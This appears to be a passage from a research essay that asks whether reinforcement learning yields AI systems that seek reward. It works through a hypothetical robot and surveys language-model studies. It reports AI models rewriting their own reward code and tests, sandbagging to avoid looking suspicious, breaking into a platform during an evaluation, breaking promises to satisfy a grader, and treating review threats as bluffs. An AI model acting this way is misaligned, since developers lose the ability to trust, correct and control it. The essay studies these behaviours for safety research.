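The kind of message also seems to matter. *Hooked on a feeling* reports that emotional anti-smoking messages changed automatic evaluations of smoking more than factual ones did. A manual for a reward circuit is presumably closer to a factual message. *The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses* found that verbal information changed children's beliefs about how frightening an animal was, but not their automatic attitudes toward it. The researchers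 thought their test might not have been sensitive enough to detect a change in those attitudes.

If words could change the value function directly, they would be a bigger challenge to Byrnes. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes a model in which they do. Someone who hears that a shop's white chocolate ice cream is exceptionally good starts with a value of 0.8 for it instead of 0, before tasting any. Another version also makes the recommendation hard to unlearn, by increasing the effect of good experiences and reducing the effect of bad ones. Suppose the ice cream turns out to be worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one cone would normally lower its value from 0.8 to 0.72. If the recommendation halves the effect of bad experiences, the value falls only to 0.76.

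A robot built like that might want its button pressed before anyone had ever pressed it, because somebody had praised the button. But the model describes the effect of advice without explaining why people take it. People who take a friend's advice about ice cream have eaten ice cream before and have reasons to trust the friend. Rigoli also discusses people who adopt the aims they see others pursue. On Byrnes's account, such imitation ultimately depends on innate social drives, which a robot rewarded only by a button would lack.

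None of these studies described reward itself to someone who had never experienced anything like it, which would be the most direct test of the cocaine example. But they suggest that a description has more effect when the listener already values something related to it. Before its first press, a robot with a reset value function values nothing, so even a very good explanation of reward should not motivate it. After a hundred presses, it values something that the explanation can connect to. If the thought of the wire then brought the button to mind half as strongly as a real press does, shorting the wire might score about 5 out of 10. The robot might not choose that over a real press, but it could choose it over doing nothing.

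### Keeping reward out of the inputs

One reader suggested to Byrnes that designers could avoid much of this by leaving reward out of the world-model's inputs. People seem to be aware of something like reward, presumably because the brain's world-model receives information about it, but engineers wouldn't have to copy that arrangement. Without the input, the AI would have no ready-made variable for its own reward, so it couldn't come to value one. The reader called this a hacky patch that would stop working if the AI started inspecting its own running code. Byrnes had vaguely imagined that engineers would instead find the concept of reward inside the trained AI and disconnect it from the value function.

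An AI could also infer its reward without looking at any code. If you eat twenty delicious dishes that all contain cashews, you will probably notice that you love cashews. A robot could notice patterns in its own desires the same way. If the person freezes it to deliver a hidden reward each time it puts a bag in a can, it may notice that it is growing keener on doing so, and it could tell from the gaps in its clock that something happened each time. If it had read about reinforcement learning, it could guess that it was being rewarded for putting bags in cans.

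Removing the input might still help, because the robot's inference that it was rewarded may come too late to receive much credit. The robot might not work out that it had received a reward until an hour after its value function had changed. A signal it could watch in real time would be much more dangerous. In Byrnes's dialogue, the optimist warns against watching a brain signal that reliably comes half a second before reward, because anyone who did would soon want that signal very badly. Removing the input can't stop the robot from forming the concept, but it takes away one of the best opportunities for the concept to gain value. It makes no difference if the reward is signaled by a button that the robot can see.

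The robot could also think of its reward either as the verdict the person would give under the present system of inspection, or as whatever verdict actually comes out, even if the robot has interfered. Both ideas predict the same rewards until the robot first interferes. A robot that valued the verdict under the present system would have no reason to tamper with the system, however well it understood that tampering would work.

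### Telling the robot before, during or after training

Suppose the button stays hidden, and someone explains to the tidying robot exactly how it works. Byrnes, Turner and Cohen would expect different outcomes depending on when the robot hears this. The entries for Turner below assume that his reasoning also applies to a brain-like learner.

| When the robot hears about the button | Byrnes | Turner | Cohen |
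|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first reward | The explanation creates no desire, but the button can gain value if the robot thinks about it as rewards arrive | Training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start, so reward-seeking is more likely | The robot tests what its reward depends on once a test seems worth the cost |
| Partway through training | Putting bags in the can keeps most of its value, and the button gains some if the person's mistakes leave a prediction error | The robot already cares about trash, so concern for reward stays secondary | The robot runs the same test |
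| After it tidies reliably | Its desires stay much the same until it has new experiences | It goes on tidying, and may guard the button to protect its values | It tries to take control of its reward, provided it can still learn and plans far enough ahead |

If the robot could see the button, Byrnes would expect it to want the button pressed in all three cases, because the presses would create the desire whether or not anyone explained them. Turner has changed his forecast most for a robot told before training, because in 2022 he assumed a robot wouldn't know about reward so early.

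Cohen differs most clearly from the other two when the robot hears about a hidden button only after training. The explanation comes too late to have affected how the robot assigned credit for earlier rewards. If the robot heads for the button before receiving any further reward, the new belief must have changed its plans. But it might be going there to protect its interest in trash, so an observer would also have to see whether it pressed the button or only locked it away.

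## What tests on trained AI systems show

Most evidence about artificial learners comes from large language models, which usually go through some form of policy-gradient training after learning to predict text. Their designers don't give them a separate value function for comparing plans, and their weights usually stay fixed during a test, so the test doesn't change their learned preferences. The reward often comes from a *grader*, a program that scores the model's output. The model's input rarely shows the grader at work, so its situation is closest to that of a robot with a hidden button.

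These differences limit how much we can learn about Byrnes's learner from the tests. The tests are most relevant where they show which habits become stronger when rewarded, because reward shapes both kinds of system, and least relevant where the model could be imitating what it has read.

### Gaming a task without wanting reward

Language models often game their tasks. For example, a model may write code that prints the answers needed to pass the tests instead of solving the problem. This earns reward, but it doesn't show that the model wants reward.

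In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and does so by rote. They add that a model can aim at reward without gaming anything, for instance when honest work scores well. They also mention an older experiment in which a game-playing agent received reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, so it would lose reward if someone moved the coin. A brain-like robot could pick up the same habit, but it would keep learning after the coin moved.

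Telling a model not to game a task doesn't reliably stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that a model's rate of gaming was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 70% with a request not to reward hack. The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended. The model probably hadn't simply misunderstood what people wanted, but it might have been trying to pass the test rather than get the reward that followed.

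A model's written reasoning might seem to settle the matter, since many models write out their thoughts before answering and some mention reward. But Turner points out that a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X" has four possible readings:

- The model is speaking loosely and means "to do well".
- It has read that AIs reason about reward, and it writes the way such an AI would.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
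- It wants reward for its own sake.

Turner's 2022 prediction is only about the last of these. If Byrnes is right that brain-like learners imitate only when they want to, the second reading would be less of a problem for them.

A model may also represent its grader internally without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. The test found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A reader's comment under the paper quotes a further experiment from Anthropic's report on two later models. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward, but its behavior changed mostly in superficial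 matters of style and presentation.

Some readers of Turner's 2025 essay doubted that the distinction between gaming reward and pursuing it matters. One argued that an AI that does whatever makes an intact reward function give a high score will nearly always act like an AI that wants the score itself, and that the two differ only when the AI can overwrite the score. Another reader thought that OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task", where the "task" includes tampering with the tests. This goal is closer to reward than to what people intended, although the reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could.

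Someone replied that developers who expected an AI to want the number itself would need to put more effort into protecting the reward function.

### Letting a model edit its own reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a comparable opportunity. They first trained it on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views in an early task, and by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished in a later one. The researchers then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never had during training.

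The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of these it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model without the earlier training in gaming never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner counts 8 cases in about 33,000 trials, perhaps because he includes only some of the cases. He takes the rarity as support for his prediction.

Denison and colleagues' model tampered with its reward in about one trial in 730, which is far from a reliable preference for reward. That rate would matter more in a learner that kept learning. The robot that shorted its wire by accident did so only about once in 1,000 decisions, but it could learn from those accidents, while the model had no chance to learn from its edits. The result also shows that practice at mild gaming can lead to tampering in a new situation, which could happen in a brain-like learner too.

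Models have become far more capable since 2024. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated scores, rather than stealing answer keys.

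### Following the grader instead of the instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a simpler way to make reward conflict with a task. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint of o3 (a copy of the model saved late in training) reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The training run was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training.

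The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than an early checkpoint or the version of o3 that OpenAI released. It followed them even when they were written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which it decoded by reasoning alone. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it was evidently responding to the idea of a good score rather than treating any odd detail in the prompt as a clue it was supposed to use.

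Warnings reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called this misaligned or said that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

Commenters disagreed about why the model behaved this way. One argued that a model with a secret long-term goal wouldn't give itself away over something so trivial, so it probably wanted reward in that episode. Another replied that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such minor misbehavior, so even a model with a long-term goal would have little to lose, and thought nobody could tell which kind of model it was.

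In this test the model reads a description of a grader but receives no reward signal. Branwen's network was in a similar position when it tracked a record of payouts after its learning had stopped. The result shows that reinforcement learning can leave a system inclined to follow descriptions of what scores well, but not what the system would do if it had access to the reward signal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

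Models often recognize tests like this one. In an example from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, a model decided to obey the user because it thought graders would reward that, so even obedience could be a way of pursuing reward. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test instead of putting a hint in the prompt.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, it is following the grader's preference over the leaders'. The documents included the leaders' preference because a helpful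 model might otherwise use the grader's style on the assumption that users and leaders liked it too.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from the o3 run and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with the company's leaders, users or an invented European law. The results changed much less over training when the documents described a conflict between two of those alternatives, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

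Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without it. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while others described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
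|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right party. It did worst with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

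They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to game coding tests. On one measure of coding style, one model's average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. The other model's rose only from 2 to 15. So although gaming and reward-seeking are different, training that rewards gaming can make a model respond more to its grader's preferences.

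Of the tests on language models, these come closest to the case of a robot that learns after training how its hidden button works. The models received new information about what earns reward, and their behavior changed although nobody had rewarded them for acting on it. Cohen would expect this from an agent that tries to maximize reward. It could also happen in Byrnes's learner if past training had led it to value "pleasing the grader", because the new information would then change only its idea of how to please the grader.

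The models were following the favorable judgment, which comes well before the number in memory in the chain from the trash to the update. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that pursue the grader's approval only as a means to something else. Language models store beliefs and motives in the same weights, so the documents may have changed more than beliefs, whereas in a brain-like learner an experimenter could in principle change the world-model without changing the value function. The trend over training comes from a single run, and another company's training might produce a different result.

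### Why more training might produce reward-seeking

Christiano argued in 2022 that training would favor systems that aim at reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) develop that argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. On their account, a motive gains influence when it leads to behavior that training rewards. How likely a motive is to win also depends on other factors, such as how simple it is and what the model was like before reinforcement learning. They describe three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward:

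- *Fitness-seeking* is wanting reward, or something close to it in the chain of causes, such as remaining in use.
- *Scheming* is wanting something that comes later, such as long-term power, and collecting reward in order to get there.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the right behavior in every situation that training includes.

A kludge of motives might be enough for a robot with one job and one inspector. The robot could like putting trash in the can and also like hiding whatever the inspector tends to miss. But those motives wouldn't help it with an unfamiliar job, where a robot that knows what brings reward can use that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris think training could still produce a kludge if developers use only a few kinds of reward function.

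A model may keep the motive its designers intended even when the reward has errors, because it rarely discovers every way to exploit them during training. For example, a few early punishments for a trick could stop a model from ever trying a subtler version that would have been rewarded. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the strategies a model happens to explore first can determine what it learns.

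A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might affect its motives. This omission is serious for a brain-like learner such as Byrnes's robot, which leaves the wire alone because it thinks about what shorting the wire would do to its goals.

Redwood Research points out that a general motive doesn't have to be a desire for reward. An AI might want high reward over a whole episode, reinforcement for each action, or continued deployment. An AI that wanted high reward over the episode should accept a sincere offer from developers to control its own reward in a sealed-off system, even if accepting exposed its motive. An AI that wanted to stay deployed might refuse, because the developers could decide not to use it if it accepted.

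*Fitness-Seekers* called it far from certain that AIs of this family would arise. A few months later, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argued that current models' misbehavior increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of the selection argument into equations and computer simulations but doesn't test a trained system. In the model, each attempt at a training task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. The equations track how common such reasoning is, how well the AI performs with and without it, how quickly performance improves in each case, and how much learning in one task carries over to others.

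With a single task, reasoning about reward can win out over the ordinary skill if it works better from the start and the ordinary skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start level and reasoning about reward improves faster. The ordinary skill has an advantage because it gets most of the practice.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose the robot reasons about reward in 1 of every 100 attempts, so the odds are 1 to 99. This reasoning helps at first, and by the time ordinary tidying has caught up, training has multiplied the odds by e, or about 2.7. The robot still reasons about reward in less than 3% of attempts. Now suppose it has 20 jobs, and each job also adds a fifth of its effect to every other job. The exponent rises from 1 to 1 + 19 × 0.2, and the odds grow by a factor of

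e^4.8 ≈ 121

They become about 121 to 99, so the robot reasons about reward in roughly 55% of attempts.

In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The boundary between where reward-seeking does and doesn't take over is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The pattern also held when the simulated tasks differed from one another, provided that reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills.

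The model's result depends heavily on those conditions, and nobody has shown that they hold in real training. The model also assumes that practice at the ordinary skill doesn't make reasoning about reward more effective, which its author considers unrealistic. One commenter wanted the equations to include how hard a skill is to learn, since reasoning about reward might not be worth learning if it depended on already being good at the task. The same commenter noted that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, so generality alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other skills.

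This suggests that pressing the same button for many different jobs would push a brain-like learner toward wanting the press rather than wanting any particular job done. But in a reply to a commenter on *Physics of RL*, its author said that the model doesn't distinguish between ways of thinking about reward. It treats "What does the grader want?" and "What number is in this part of memory?" the same way, so it can't predict whether the learner would go for the button or the wire.

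### Turner's forecasts

In December 2025 Turner published two forecasts and criteria for judging them. The first is that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication would have to demonstrate a system that meets three requirements. The table compares these requirements with the results above.

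| Turner's requirement | *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Odd and even numbers | Promise-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without reward, more than 70% of the time in diverse tasks | No, tampering was very rare | Partly, but only in one toy task | No, finishing the task was what the grader supposedly rewarded |
| This comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so | Doubtful, since the training tasks deliberately rewarded gaming | Yes | Mostly, though the documents then changed the model's beliefs |
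| It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward | Yes, in a few trials | No | No, it deceived a supervisor |

None of these results meets all three requirements. The 87% rate of promise-breaking measures a choice between honesty and finishing the task, so it does not count toward the 70% threshold. The number test is closer to the choice Turner describes, because the model gives up what the user asked for in order to satisfy a grader, but the model does not try to alter the signal.

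The second forecast uses the same criteria as the first but also requires evidence that the behavior didn't come from stories about AI. Researchers could provide this by repeating the result in a model trained without any text about AI, by showing that the behavior persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotype of badly behaved AIs, or by tracing the behavior to reinforcement learning alone. Such a result would be better evidence about Byrnes's robot, which wouldn't simply imitate those stories.
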